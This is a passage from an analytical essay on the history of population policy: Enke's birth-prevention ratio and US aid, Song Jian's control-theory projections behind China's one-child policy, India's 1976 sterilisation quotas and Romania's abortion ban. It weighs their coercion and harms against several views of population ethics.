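Enke's ratio reached the White House almost a year before his article came out. In late April 1965 Robert Komer sent President Lyndon Johnson a short note about foreign aid, *Memorandum From Robert Komer of the National Security Council Staff*. Komer wrote that resources spent on slowing population growth could be 100 times more effective in raising output per head, and that in many countries 1 per cent of development spending might achieve as much this way as the other 99 per cent. He warned that these were one economist's figures, but suggested gradually using aid as an incentive for poor countries to do more about their birth rates. In a covering message to a colleague he called the note "a little flank attack", and the next day he passed on two papers that Enke had written at RAND, an American research organisation.

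On 25 June Johnson told the United Nations in San Francisco that "less than $5 invested in population control" was worth $100 invested in economic growth. Lam, who quotes the speech, says Enke's papers were reportedly responsible for the remark. The timing is consistent with this, and two months later, in *Letter to Secretary General U Thant*, Johnson (1965) recalled raising the subject in San Francisco. But the speech's ratio of 20 to 1 is a fifth of the figure in Komer's note, and none of these documents explains the change. Enke's work probably lay behind the speech, though the surviving evidence for the link is circumstantial.

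Johnson had taken up the subject before he heard of Enke's ratio. In January 1965 he promised to look for new ways to deal with "the explosion in world population" (Lasher, 2015, *The State of the Union Address That Kickstarted International Family Planning Programs*). Later policy was also more cautious than one might expect from the ratio. According to the State Department's *Summary* of its records from the period, a White House staff review in late 1965 concluded that the United States should respond only to requests for help and not press particular population policies on other countries.

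Much of the push for money came from Congress. The State Department's *Editorial Note* describes a 1967 amendment, backed by 19 senators, to provide $50 million a year for three years for voluntary family planning abroad. Officials who analysed the debate concluded that Congress wanted the aid to go only to voluntary programmes. American policy thus adopted Enke's condition as well as his enthusiasm. The ratio probably helped officials argue for spending that many politicians already favoured.

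### Simon's reply

Julian Simon, an American economist who later became well known for defending population growth, at first disputed Enke's method more than his conclusion. Livingstone reports that in 1969 Simon pointed out that, by Enke's reasoning, income per head over the next 15 years would probably be highest if nobody had any babies, but a decade or so after that the country would begin to run out of workers. Simon still estimated, using a fuller model of the economy, that birth control was about forty times as productive as other investment.

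Simon later argued, in *The Welfare Effect of an Additional Child Cannot be Stated Simply* (1975), that an additional person may raise or lower welfare, depending on the economy the child is born into, the stage of life considered and, most of all, the welfare criterion. In Enke's own example, for instance, the child is a burden on other people at age 10 and a help to them at 30, but someone who counts the child's own life as a good may think the birth worthwhile at either age.

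Simon later explained his own criterion in *The Key Values*, a chapter of his book *The Ultimate Resource 2*. He ridiculed income per head as a goal because removing the poorer half of a population would raise it, and repeating this would keep raising it until only the richest person was left. He instead judged an outcome better if it contained more people enjoying life and nobody was worse off. This is the first step of the mere addition paradox, but on a critical-level view, adding people does not make an outcome better if their lives fall below the critical level.

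Simon's criterion does not reverse Enke's result by itself. In Enke's example, other people lose when the child is born, at least for 15 years, so the criterion is inconclusive. Simon also relied on the factual belief that population growth makes people richer in the long run. He added that he would find government coercion odious even if there were an economic argument for it.

### What it costs to prevent a birth

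Enke's cost estimates were also weaker than his precise figures suggested. His hundredfold ratio implies that preventing a birth costs about $6.70. Livingstone cites a detailed study that put the cost at $25 to $30 for a programme in Taichung, Taiwan, where conditions were unusually favourable. At that cost, the ratio falls from 100 to about 25. Leibenstein had found estimates as high as $7,000, at which point spending on factories would raise income per head more than spending on birth control.

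The difference in cost comes mostly from persuading people and keeping them in the programme. Across nine countries, on average only 55 per cent of women fitted with an intrauterine device still had it after two years, so many births were merely postponed. Livingstone expected costs to rise as a programme moved from couples seeking help to reluctant ones. Still, $263 is about nine times the higher Taiwanese figure, so Enke's case holds for a programme like Taichung's even after the costs are corrected. The more damaging objections concern what he counted as a benefit.

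### The Copenhagen Consensus ratios

In 2012, Hans-Peter Kohler estimated that family planning yields benefits of $90 to $150 for every dollar spent. He was writing for the Copenhagen Consensus, a project in which economists compare the benefits of different ways to spend aid money. His estimate resembles Enke's figure of 100 partly by coincidence, because Enke's figure compares the effects of two investments on income per head. The comparable ratio from Enke's article would be about 50 to 1, since he valued a prevented birth at $263 and thought a mixed national programme could prevent one for about $5. Kohler also counted benefits that Enke had left out, including fewer deaths among mothers and infants.

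Lam, whom the project invited to respond, thought Kohler had set the costs too low and the benefits too high. Kohler's costs came from a report on 215 million women with an "unmet need" for contraception, meaning they did not want a child soon, or ever, but were not using contraception. The report assumed that they would use it if supply improved. In a 2008 survey in Kenya, however, only 12 per cent of such women mentioned lack of access, lack of knowledge or cost. About half mentioned health reasons, such as fear of side effects, and 31 per cent gave reasons such as religion or a husband's opposition. In a randomised trial in Zambia, vouchers for free and prompt contraception reduced unwanted births when women received them privately, but not when couples received them together.

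Lam objects to counting government savings on schools and clinics as a benefit of preventing a birth, because many parents would have been willing to pay those costs themselves to have the child, and the child would later have paid taxes. He also rejects income per head as a measure of benefit, for the reasons he gives against Enke. Avoided deaths seem to him a sounder benefit, although he doubts the numbers.

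Lam still thinks Nigeria and other African countries should worry about high fertility, and that helping women have the number of children they want is a high priority for any health system. But he does not accept that these ratios show an extra dollar does more good in family planning than in education or malaria control.

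## China's one-child policy and the mathematics behind it

In 1980 China's government limited couples to one child, taking over a decision that Enke, who put a price on a prevented birth, had left to parents. It kept the limit until 2015, with exceptions for much of the countryside. Song Jian, a missile scientist, supplied projections that made the limit look like a scientific necessity. He had started studying population after hearing about Dutch research on the fastest way to shrink one.

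### A missile scientist visits Twente

Song trained in the Soviet Union and specialised in cybernetics, the study of how to control machines and other systems. His patron was Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser, according to the UC Irvine School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010). According to a Chinese version of a Wall Street Journal report on Wenxuecity (2024), Red Guards persecuted social scientists during the Cultural Revolution, while the army sent Song to a rocket base in the Gobi desert to keep him out of the turmoil.

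In the spring of 1975, Song arrived unannounced with a Chinese delegation at what is now the University of Twente. The professor best placed to receive him was away, so a young mathematician, Geert Jan Olsder, looked after him. Olsder later described the day to Waning in *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*. When the two men ran out of conversation, they went for a beer, and Olsder brought up his group's work on population growth, which immediately interested Song. They met again in 1978 at a conference in Helsinki, and some accounts begin the story with that meeting.

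### The fastest path to a smaller population

*Population Planning; a Distributed Time Optimal Control Problem*, by Olsder and Strijbos, treats population the way engineers treat a rocket, as a control problem. Such a problem has a state, which describes the system at each moment, and a control, which the engineer adjusts so that the state reaches a goal.

Here the state is the age profile, meaning the number of people at every age. The country has no migration. If *p*(*t*, *r*) is the density of people aged *r* at time *t*, and *μ*(*r*) is the death rate at that age, then

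∂*p*/∂*t* + ∂*p*/∂*r* = −*μ*(*r*)*p*.

The left side is the rate of change in the size of a group of people as they age, and the right side subtracts those who die. New people enter only at age zero, and the planner controls *u*(*t*), the number born per unit of time. Together with the starting age profile and the death rates, that choice determines the population's size and age structure at every later time.

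The goal is a smaller population with the same proportions at each age, reached as soon as possible. With no other conditions, the planner would simply cut births at once to the number that sustains the target population, then wait one maximum lifetime until everybody born earlier had died. But a sudden cut would leave few workers to support many old people, so Olsder and Strijbos require people of working age to make up at least a set share of the population at all times.

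In the simplest example, nobody dies before the maximum age, everyone works for the first half of life, and workers must always be at least a third of the population. The smallest population the planner can reach in two lifetimes is an eighth of the original. One way is to halve births immediately, again after half a lifetime, and again after a full lifetime. With a maximum age of 80, this takes 160 years. Cutting births straight to an eighth would take only 80 years, but 40 years in, workers would be a ninth of the population.

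Olsder and Strijbos wrote that they were "not concerned with the social and political problems involved" in running such a programme. Their equations have no term for what parents want, since the planner chooses the number of births directly. The equations also don't distinguish women from men, so a shortage of girls could not show up in the results. Births can fall as low as zero, and Olsder and Strijbos note at the end that a minimum level of fertility was one constraint they had not considered. The equations do account for ageing, through a minimum share of workers.

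The only criterion for judging a plan is the time it takes. Enke had at least measured how a birth affected other people's consumption, but this criterion ignores welfare entirely. A plan that relied on free contraception would score the same as one that relied on forced abortion if both produced the same births in the same years.

Chinese researchers later made the mathematics more realistic. *Bilinear Optimal Control with Constraints in Population Systems* uses women's fertility rate as the control instead of the number of births, so births also depend on the number of women of childbearing age. It adds "psychological and stability constraints", which presumably limit how far or how fast a government can lower fertility. But the aim is still to steer the population to a desired state.

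### Four billion or 700 million

Late in 1979 Song began sending officials reports on how China's population would grow at different levels of fertility. He calculated that if women went on having three children each, China would have 4.26 billion people by 2080. It had nearly a billion in 1979, so the projection implied growth of about 1.5 per cent a year for a century.

This calculation doesn't require control theory. A 2022 blog post, The Seneca Effect's *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation*, describes Song's curves as plain extrapolation that anyone could have done with pencil and paper. The arithmetic was sound, but a scenario with fertility fixed at three children per woman was already out of date when officials read it. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) reports that fertility had fallen from nearly six around 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the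 decade.

Song's group also claimed that the best population for China in about 2080 was 700 million or less, and that reaching this target would require fertility closer to one child than to two. In a model like Olsder's, the planner chooses the target, so the mathematics could not have produced this number. Whyte and colleagues say the group drew on *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, and other Western warnings about overpopulation from that time. The Seneca Effect disputes the connection, saying that the only such work Song is known to have cited is *Blueprint for Survival*, which had nothing to do with the Club. However, the Club of Rome inspired Olsder's own research, so Song had met its ideas at least second-hand.

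Calling 700 million the best population also assumes a standard for comparing populations of different sizes. Whyte and colleagues report that China's leaders sought any way to speed up economic growth per head. By that standard, which Enke also used, a smaller population may well be better. On the total view, 700 million people are better than today's 1.4 billion only if their average welfare is more than twice as high. Presenting 700 million as a scientific optimum hid the choice between these standards.

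### Whether the model changed the decision

The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has done most to make Song's role known. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she argues that between 1978 and 1980 Song redefined China's population problem, devised the one-child solution and persuaded the leaders that it was the only one. Her book *Just One Child* describes a handful of aerospace engineers taking over population policymaking, with a strategy that treated people like missiles.

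The strongest evidence against this account comes from the dates in 「一胎化」政策形成的時代背景 (2009), the demographer Liang Zhongtang's article on how the one-child policy came about. In February 1978 Premier Hua Guofeng set a target of cutting population growth below 1 per cent a year within three years. In June a group of officials under Vice-Premier Chen Muhua met to work out how to reach it, and in October the Party endorsed their formula that one child was best and two the maximum. In January 1979 a national meeting of birth-planning officials called for economic penalties for couples who had a second child. Liang treats this as the start of the one-child policy.

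Song's team had little standing at first. When his colleague Li Guangyuan asked to attend a population conference in November 1978, the organiser thought an engineer did not belong there and admitted him only as a listener. Li was received much better at a conference in Chengdu in December 1979, where he announced that a computer could project the population for a century in under an hour. The director of the state birth-planning office was visibly pleased. Letters from February 1980 convinced Liang that Chen had not known of Song's research before then. By 2 February Chen was already saying that 95 per cent of urban couples and 90 per cent of rural ones should stop at one child.

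Liang opposed the policy from the beginning, so he is not a neutral witness. But much of his chronology comes from official documents and newspapers of the time, and Whyte and colleagues agree that the leadership was considering a one-child limit in 1978. They caution that the record of how it decided is still unclear. Olsder thinks China would have adopted the policy without him, perhaps at another time or in a slightly different form.

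Song's work probably didn't give the leaders the idea of a one-child limit. It gave them a reason to keep the limit and made it harder for critics without computers to object. At Chengdu, Liang concluded from the officials' reaction that they would accept Song's methods. He had been warning that the limit would lead to an ageing population, a shortage of workers and families in which one child had to support two parents and four grandparents. In March 1980 Tian Xueyuan, who worked with Song, also discussed ageing publicly in an article in the *People's Daily*.

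China's leaders did not need the one-child limit to meet their own population target. From 1980 they justified the limit as the way to keep the population under 1.2 billion in 2000. Liang reports that forecasts based on the 1982 census, including Song's, put the population in 2000 at 1.06 billion if the limit held. Liang also reports that every rural couple could have had two children without the population exceeding 1.2 billion. Whyte and colleagues make a similar point, citing a 1985 study by John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh, that two children with a long gap between them could have brought fertility down to about the replacement level of 2.1. A planner given only the population target would have had no reason to prefer the harsher policy.

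### Enforcing the limit

Coercion began a decade before the one-child policy, with a campaign under the slogan "later, longer, fewer". In the cities, women could not marry before 25, and couples could have two children, at least four years apart. Rural couples could have three. Birth-planning workers kept records of each woman's contraception and menstrual cycle. They harassed women with unauthorised pregnancies to make them have abortions, and threatened to deny extra babies household registration, and with it ration coupons and schooling.

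The operations peaked in 1983, when Chinese doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations and inserted 17.8 million intrauterine devices. Liang describes officials who led away farmers' oxen, tore down houses and marched groups of people to operations, including some whose health made surgery dangerous. He told Marketplace (2010) that a woman on the table before a forced abortion had looked at him as if to ask why this was happening.

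Everyone who underwent these operations was alive when the government chose the policy, so the harm to them counts even on the existing-people view. But only a side constraint against forced surgery would have ruled out the 1983 campaign regardless of what it achieved.

The campaign did little to lower fertility at first. Fertility dipped in 1980, then rose and fluctuated for most of the decade. One cause was a 1980 marriage law that in practice made it easier to marry younger than the earlier campaign had allowed. The average age at first marriage dropped by about two years, which alone accounted for at least 16 per cent of the rise in fertility in 1981.

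The leadership soon began to relax the policy. In September 1981 the Party's secretariat considered letting all rural couples have a second child, or only those whose first child was a girl. Provincial leaders opposed any loosening, and the Party's 1982 instruction made exceptions only for families with "real difficulties". Many local officials used this vague wording to refuse almost everyone. In 1984 the secretariat privately told the birth-planning commission that most rural couples with a daughter should gradually be allowed another child, but that the commission should not say so publicly. Liang thinks it took until about 1992 for the whole country to apply this rule. Even then, if everyone had obeyed, nearly two-thirds of the population would have had only one child.

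Liang also won permission for an experiment in Yicheng county, Shanxi, which from the mid-1980s allowed couples two children if they married late and waited between births. By the 2000 census, the county's birth rate was below the national average. Fertility in Yicheng had already fallen sharply in the 1970s, and one county can't represent all of China, but the experiment is good evidence that a two-child rule need not have led to a surge in births.

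### What officials could no longer count

By 2005 the policy's harms included a shortage of girls. Wang (2005), in *Can China Afford to Continue Its One-Child Policy?*, lists a disproportionate number of male births, which he attributes to sex-selective abortion, and higher death rates among infant and young girls. Olsder, defending the policy, points out that many parents had wanted a son before 1980. But the one-child limit made that preference more dangerous for girls, because a couple whose first child was a daughter might not be allowed to try again for a son.

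Wang also reports that the system for registering births had lost its credibility. Officials had a motive to hide births because, under the "one-veto rule", they could lose a promotion or a job for missing the birth target, however well the local economy was doing. Liang estimates that more than half of the roughly 20 million births a year broke the rules, and describes how rural organisations learned to satisfy inspectors with false statistics. Enforcement was therefore making it harder to measure the birth rate, which planners needed to know to control the population with a model based on that rate.

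The 2000 census counted 1.24 billion people, which officials adjusted to 1.26 billion. Liang calculates that the population would have been no more than 1.1 billion if everyone had obeyed the one-child policy, and concludes that the policy did nothing to control the population. The gap is evidence of widespread disobedience, but it is not enough to support his conclusion, because calculating how many births the policy prevented also requires an estimate of how many there would have been without it.

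### The claim of 400 million prevented births

China's government says its policy prevented 400 million births, and presented this as a contribution to the world at the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen. Whyte and colleagues traced the figure to an internal study for the birth-planning commission in the late 1990s. The researchers took the trend in the birth rate from 1950 to 1970, when it fell from 37.0 to 33.4 births per thousand people, and extended it in a straight line to 28.43 in 1998. They added up the yearly differences between this line and the actual birth rate, and arrived at 338 million prevented births between 1970 and 1998. Officials later moved the starting date to 1980 and raised the total to 400 million.

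Moving the start date earlier credited the one-child policy with the fall in fertility during the 1970s, when most of the decline took place. That fall also reduced later births, because the smaller generation born in those years had fewer children in total.

The official study's straight-line projection of China's birth rate is an equally serious problem. Whyte and colleagues compared it with the record of 16 countries, including Brazil, Thailand and South Korea, that had similar birth rates in 1970 but no compulsory limits. Their average fell from 35.55 per thousand in 1970 to 21.96 in 1998, and by that measure the projection for China was 29 per cent too high by 1998. Even this comparison may overstate how many children Chinese couples would have had without the limits, because China's economy grew much faster than those of the other countries and growth usually lowers birth rates.

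The comparison doesn't show that coercion was ineffective. Whyte and colleagues think coercion played the dominant part in the steep decline of the 1970s, while the decline after 1980 was mostly due to economic development. They call the claim of 400 million "entirely bogus" but don't offer another figure. Any estimate depends on guessing how many children couples would have had if left alone, over decades in which incomes, schooling and city life were all changing.

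The government treats each prevented birth as a benefit to everyone else. On the total view, each one is also the loss of a life, which is a serious loss if that life would have been good. A totalist who accepted the official estimate of prevented births would therefore have a stronger objection to the policy than one who accepted the critics' lower estimate, unless the children's absence made other people much better off.

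### From one child to three

When the Party announced the limit in an open letter in 1980, it told members that the population problem would ease in 30 years and a different policy would then be possible. Fertility was below the replacement level after little more than ten years. The population continued to grow because there were still so many young women, and the government kept the limit in place. In 2013 it allowed couples to have a second child if either partner was an only child, in 2015 it announced a limit of two for everyone, and in 2021 it raised this to three. Waning reports that no restrictions remained by 2024.

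In a 2010 essay defending the policy, Song wrote that China had defused its population bomb. He expected the population to start falling only after 2035, but the decline began in 2022. In 2023 the population fell by another two million, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Population Decline Continues*, and fertility was approaching one child per woman. Births that year were down by more than 500,000, and the number of women of childbearing age by more than three million. Researchers in Melbourne and Shanghai then cut their forecast of China's population at the end of the century from 597 million to 525 million, well below the target Song's group had set for about 2080.

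The government now urges couples to have three children and promotes a "birth-friendly culture". James Liang, an economist who chairs the travel company Trip.com, estimates that raising fertility even to 1.4 children per woman would take direct subsidies worth 5 per cent of national income, about as much as the country spends on education. His company pays long-serving employees 10,000 yuan a year for each child until the child turns five.

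Money may not be enough to raise China's birth rate. Think Global Health cites a 2021 survey of 14,418 Chinese college students in which 49 per cent of the women and 74 per cent of the men had a strong intention to marry. The women planned to have 1.19 children on average.

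## Sterilisation in India and forced births in Romania

China's government used to punish couples for having a second child and now encourages them to have a third. Two other governments also used force to change the number of births in the same period. India sterilised more than eight million people in 1976–77 to reduce births, while Romania banned most abortions from 1966 to 1989 to increase them.

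### How a national target became a teacher's quota

India's family planning programme began in 1951. From the mid-1960s the central government set each state a yearly target for sterilisations and paid people who agreed to the operation. According to *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022), officials decided how far the birth rate should fall and then divided the necessary operations among the states. They used a formula whose factors included population, female literacy and past results.

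On 25 June 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency. Over the next 21 months her government jailed opponents without trial, censored the press and postponed elections. Her son Sanjay, who held no public office, made family planning his chief cause.

A new population policy followed in April 1976. In *Population Policy Statement by Dr. Karan Singh* (Singh, 1976), the health minister warned that India's 600 million people might become a billion by the end of the century, and that population growth had already used up much of the country's economic progress. He decided against a national law on compulsory sterilisation only because many areas lacked the clinics and staff to apply one. He said states that felt ready could pass such laws themselves. He also made 8 per cent of central aid to state plans depend on family planning results.

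The government also raised its payments for sterilisation. Singh announced that from May 1976 it would pay 150 rupees for each sterilisation of a person with two or fewer living children, 100 rupees for someone with three and 70 for someone with four or more. Part of the money had to cover drugs and dressings. Like Enke's bonuses, the payments were highest where an operation was likely to prevent the most births.

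The national target for 1976–77 was 4.26 million sterilisations, up from 2.49 million the year before. Many state leaders wanted to impress Sanjay Gandhi, and together the states raised the combined target to about 9 million. Uttar Pradesh, whose share of the national target was 400,000, aimed for 1.5 million.

*Theorizing the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power* uses the records of a later commission of inquiry to show how sterilisation quotas applied to individual employees. In Andhra Pradesh, each primary health centre had to produce 75 cases a month, and each teacher 20 a year. In Haryana, everyone involved had the same quota of 15 a month, whether or not they worked in health care. Bihar stopped the salaries of primary school teachers who fell short. Assam ordered the dismissal of family planning educators with poor results, and Rajasthan entered district officers' results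 in the confidential reports that decided promotions.

### From payments to threats

Public employees passed the pressure on to the public. Ticket inspectors offered passengers without tickets a vasectomy instead of a fine or jail. Contractors told building labourers to choose between the operation and their wages, and teachers threatened pupils with lower marks if their parents refused. In Karnataka, a senior police officer told his subordinates to send arrested beggars to hospital for sterilisation.

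Some states already gave priority for houses and loans to people who had accepted family planning, and Singh let each state decide how far to take this. Where housing is scarce, such priority also penalises people who refuse the operation, because they move down the queue. Government employees faced more direct pressure. Haryana ordered those with three or more children to be sterilised by the end of October 1976, and warned that it would discipline anyone who had still not complied a month after that.

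The worst cases involved the police. At a conference in Haryana in October 1976, senior officers agreed that it was better to send too many police to support the campaign than too few, since large numbers tended to break resistance. Days later, on 6 November, police surrounded the village of Uttawar, whose residents had asked to wait until after the harvest. According to *Theorizing the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power*, the police arrested the men on a charge of anti-national activity and took them to a clinic, where staff sterilised them despite doctors' objections that some were not eligible.

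Most of the people sterilised during the Emergency were men. A vasectomy is quicker and safer than sterilising a woman, and officials could find men in stations and markets without entering anyone's home. The men were mostly poor, and many were illiterate or belonged to lower castes. Pelras and Renk cite intelligence reports that officials singled out Muslims and members of India's tribal minorities. They calculate that the year's operations equalled about 8 per cent of couples with a woman of childbearing age.

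### Official counts

The official total for 1976–77 is 8.13 million sterilisations, nearly twice the national target, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025), a written reply to a question in parliament. States in and around the capital exceeded their targets by the most. Delhi reported 138,517 operations against a target of 29,000, and Haryana 222,000 against 52,000. Kerala, in the far south, fell slightly short of its target.

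The government that replaced Indira Gandhi's set up a commission of inquiry under J. C. Shah, a retired chief justice. According to the ministry, the commission received 548 complaints that unmarried people had been sterilised, and reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. Pelras and Renk cite different figures from the commission: 1,690 deaths, 9,566 complaints of compulsion, and 110,701 people who were ineligible because they were unmarried, were over 55 or had fewer than two children. All these figures count only reported cases, so the true numbers could well be higher.

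The member of parliament whose question produced the Ministry of Home Affairs' figures also asked whether government records distinguished voluntary from forced operations, and whether victims had been compensated. The ministry gave targets and totals for every state, but it did not separate voluntary from forced operations or mention compensation.

Nobody stood trial for what the Shah Commission found. Parliament created two special courts in 1979, but after Indira Gandhi returned to power the Supreme Court ruled that they had no legal basis, according to an archive's introduction to the commission's report. Her government also withdrew the published report, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Anti-Gandhi report withdrawn by Govt*. In 1983 she and the Chinese official Qian Xinzhong received the first United Nations Population Award.

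### Votes, births and vaccinations

Indira Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost it. Her Congress party lost every seat it had held in Haryana, Delhi and Uttar Pradesh but gained seats in several southern states. Pelras and Renk find that its losses were largest in the states that had most exceeded their sterilisation targets. Voters in those states may also have been angry about arrests and slum clearances, so the pattern alone does not prove that sterilisation decided the result. But the opposition made sterilisation a main theme of its campaign, and some Congress leaders apologised for it. The new government declared itself "totally against" any law for compulsory sterilisation (NPTEL's *Revision by Janata Party* reproduces its policy).

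The effect of India's sterilisations on births is hard to detect. Pelras and Renk compare birth rates in 1971–76 and 1976–81. Rates fell in every state, but they fell no more in states that had carried out many sterilisations for their size than in the others.

By a rough calculation, 8.13 million operations would lower India's birth rate by 2 per thousand, whereas Singh wanted to bring it down from 35 per thousand to 25. Enke assumed that a couple using birth control would otherwise have had 0.15 births a year, so the operations would prevent about 1.2 million births a year, when India had some 21 million. Even this estimate assumes that every operation was performed on someone likely to have more children, but a widower of 60 counted towards a quota as much as a father of 25. Fewer people also took up contraception of any kind in the years after the Emergency.

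The campaign seems to have harmed children's health as well. Pelras and Renk compared children born after the Emergency with older children in the same family or village. The younger children's chance of having had any vaccine fell by about 14 percentage points more in a state that had carried out twice as many sterilisations as its target than in a state that had just met its target. The results for the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus were in the same direction but less certain. Mothers in states that exceeded their targets breastfed for as long as before, which suggests that they cared for their children no less, and health services did not shrink more there than elsewhere. Pelras and Renk conclude that parents had lost trust in the health service, though they had no direct measure of trust.

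### Romania's abortion ban

In the mid-1960s Romania had about 1.1 million abortions a year, or 3.9 in the average woman's lifetime. Horga, Gerdts and Potts, in *The remarkable story of Romanian women's struggle to manage their fertility*, call this the highest figure ever recorded. The country had legalised abortion in 1957 but restricted modern contraceptives. In October 1966 its communist leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, issued Decree 770, which banned abortion except for women who were over 45 or already had four children, and in cases of rape, incest, danger to the woman's life or congenital defects.

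Even abortions that the law allowed needed the approval of a state commission, and a woman who had an illegal abortion could go to prison for up to three years, according to E-International Relations' *Bodies of Resistance*. By 1967 pharmacies no longer stocked condoms, pills or intrauterine devices. Childless people aged 25 or over, married or not, paid higher income tax, while the state raised child allowances and cut taxes for families.

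Fertility almost doubled, from 1.9 children per woman just before the ban to 3.6 in 1967–68. Women then found other ways to avoid births, including smuggled contraceptives and illegal abortions, and the rate fell to 2.9 in 1970 and 2.2 in the early 1980s. The state responded with more surveillance. Ceaușescu ordered prosecutors and police to intervene in hospitals when a pregnant woman came in bleeding. In the 1980s doctors examined women at their workplaces to detect pregnancies early, so that the authorities would notice if a pregnancy did not end in a birth.

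Maternal deaths in Romania rose from 85 per 100,000 live births in 1965 to 169 in 1989, and unsafe abortion accounted for 147 of the 169. The new government repealed the abortion ban within days of Ceaușescu's fall in December 1989, and within a year the rate fell to 84. Horga and colleagues attribute the whole rise to the restrictions on abortion. The evidence is unusually strong because the rate rose when the ban came in and fell when it ended, while deaths from other complications of pregnancy kept falling.

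Dumanescu and Bolovan conclude that by the end of the communist period, the level and pattern of fertility had nearly returned to what they were before the 1966 abortion ban. This may understate the ban's effect. Fertility was still about 2.3 children per woman in the late 1980s, well above the 1.9 recorded before the ban, and it fell from 2.2 to 1.8 in the first year after repeal. The upheaval of 1990 must have discouraged some couples from having children, but the ban was probably still forcing births until it ended.

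Romania's fertility rate later settled at about 1.3 children per woman. Contraceptive use rose sharply over the following two decades, but modern contraception mainly replaced abortion and did not lower fertility further. Abortions fell from 163.6 per 1,000 women in 1990 to 10.1 in 2010.

### The children born under the ban

After the regime fell, photographs of neglected children in Romanian orphanages appeared around the world. Common estimates put the number of children in state institutions at the end of 1989 at 100,000 or more. Most had living parents, who had given them up because of poverty, disability or illness. ENRS's *Decree 770* calls Cighid, a "camp" for disabled and ill children, the symbol of the policy's crimes. Kligman's *The Politics of Duplicity*, the standard study of the policy, also covers an epidemic of AIDS among infants.

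Most children born because of the ban grew up at home. The economist Cristian Pop-Eleches compared people born shortly before and shortly after the ban took effect. On average, those born after it had more schooling and better jobs, because educated women in the cities had been the most likely to have abortions and the ban raised their share of births. But when he compared children from similar families, those born after the ban did worse. Crowding may partly explain this, since schools had to absorb a generation far larger than the one before.

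The raw averages alone could mislead a planner into thinking the ban had been good for children. Neither comparison can show whether the additional children had lives worth living. Most probably did, like the man who wrote to *The Times* about his teenage mother. A person can be glad to exist and still condemn the law that forced his mother to have him.

### How quotas produce coercion

A quota can lead to coercion even if nobody at the top orders it. Suppose 80 people a month come to a clinic for sterilisation. If the quota is 75, the staff have no need to pressure anyone. If it rises to 150, they must find another 70 people, so nearly half the operations depend on persuasion, money or force. The staff cannot raise the payment, which the central government sets. They may turn to threats because these take less time than persuasion and the harm falls on someone else.

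Pressure also increased at each level of India's hierarchy. Uttar Pradesh reported 837,000 operations, more than double the central government's target but 44 per cent below the state's own. Employees could therefore lose their pay for missing the state target, even though they had helped the state far exceed the national one.

The programme did not penalise anyone for causing harm. Teachers lost their salaries if they brought in too few people, and they got credit for an operation even if they had bullied a pupil's father into it. Newspapers, courts or opposition politicians might normally have deterred such conduct, but the Emergency had silenced most of them. Indira Gandhi received intelligence reports on public opinion, so she knew something of what was happening. The complaints became a public record only after she lost power.

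There is much less evidence that individual officials had quotas in Romania, where the main instrument was a criminal ban. But there too the government focused on one number, births, and used more force when it fell. Doctors were poorly placed to resist because the party-state directly controlled the medical system, as Miron describes in *Pro-natalist politics in communist Romania, a way of controlling private life*.

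Romania did record some of the harm, because its statistics for maternal deaths included women who died after abortions, but the state did not treat these figures as a reason to change the policy. Donella Meadows, co-author of *The Limits to Growth*, asked about the deaths when she visited the country. At a party, once her official minders were out of earshot, she spoke to the head of obstetrics at a large Bucharest hospital, who told her that the rate had become "very, very high".

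### Did any population axiology recommend this?

India's policy came closest to the average view. Singh called poverty the real enemy and believed that population growth made it harder to defeat. That argument is about how well off people are rather than how many there are. But the campaign could raise average welfare only if it prevented births and the benefit outweighed the harm to the people it sterilised. There is little sign of such a benefit, and the harm was large. The campaign was also wrong on the existing-people view because of this harm, since nearly all its victims were alive when it began. On a critical-level view, preventing lives below the critical level could count in the campaign's favour, but it seems to have prevented few. On the total view, any good lives it did prevent are a further loss.

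Someone who shared Singh's expectations in 1976 might have judged the campaign differently, but would still have had to compare it with gentler ways of lowering the birth rate. Singh observed that fertility drops "almost automatically" wherever female literacy improves, but he thought India could not wait for that.

Romania's policy was based on the number of people rather than the sum of their welfare, so it only looks like an application of the total view. A child who lives a short, miserable life in an institution adds as much to a headcount as a happy child does. On the total view, that life makes the outcome worse, as does the mother's suffering, which a headcount leaves out.

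Even so, a totalist cannot easily dismiss the ban. The fall in fertility from 2.2 to 1.8 suggests that the ban added about 70,000 births in its last year, or fewer if other events in 1990 also lowered the rate. About 550 women died from unsafe abortions in the ban's last year. If nearly all the additional children had good lives, their welfare could outweigh those deaths and a great deal of other suffering. A totalist can reply that we must compare the ban with every alternative, and that better housing or larger child allowances might have led to as many births without killing anyone. This is a good reply if such measures work, which is a question of fact. Someone who thinks the ban was wrong even if nothing else would have raised the birth rate needs a different objection.

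### Objective, forecast or missing constraint

A bad objective explains more of what went wrong in Romania than in India. The Romanian state wanted births for their own sake and paid little attention to the lives that followed. India's stated aim of reducing poverty was a good one, and the trouble began when the number of operations replaced it as the goal. Williams (2014), in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, argues that the campaign was meant as a technical fix for poverty, but that the public has forgotten this and remembers only arbitrary excess. If she is right, the campaign's good aim did very little to protect the people who were sterilised.

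Poor forecasting played some part in both cases. Singh correctly forecast that India would reach a billion people around 2000, but his fear that this growth would cancel out economic progress was wrong, since income per head had roughly doubled by then. In Romania, the government may have expected the 1967 surge in births to last. But it knew by the early 1970s that births were falling again, so a mistaken forecast cannot explain why it kept the ban for nearly two more decades. *Economic Fallout of Decree 770*, a 2024 University of Chicago thesis, finds that the ban reduced household consumption in the short term and national income in the long term, although its long-term effects are difficult to separate from those of Ceaușescu's other economic policies.

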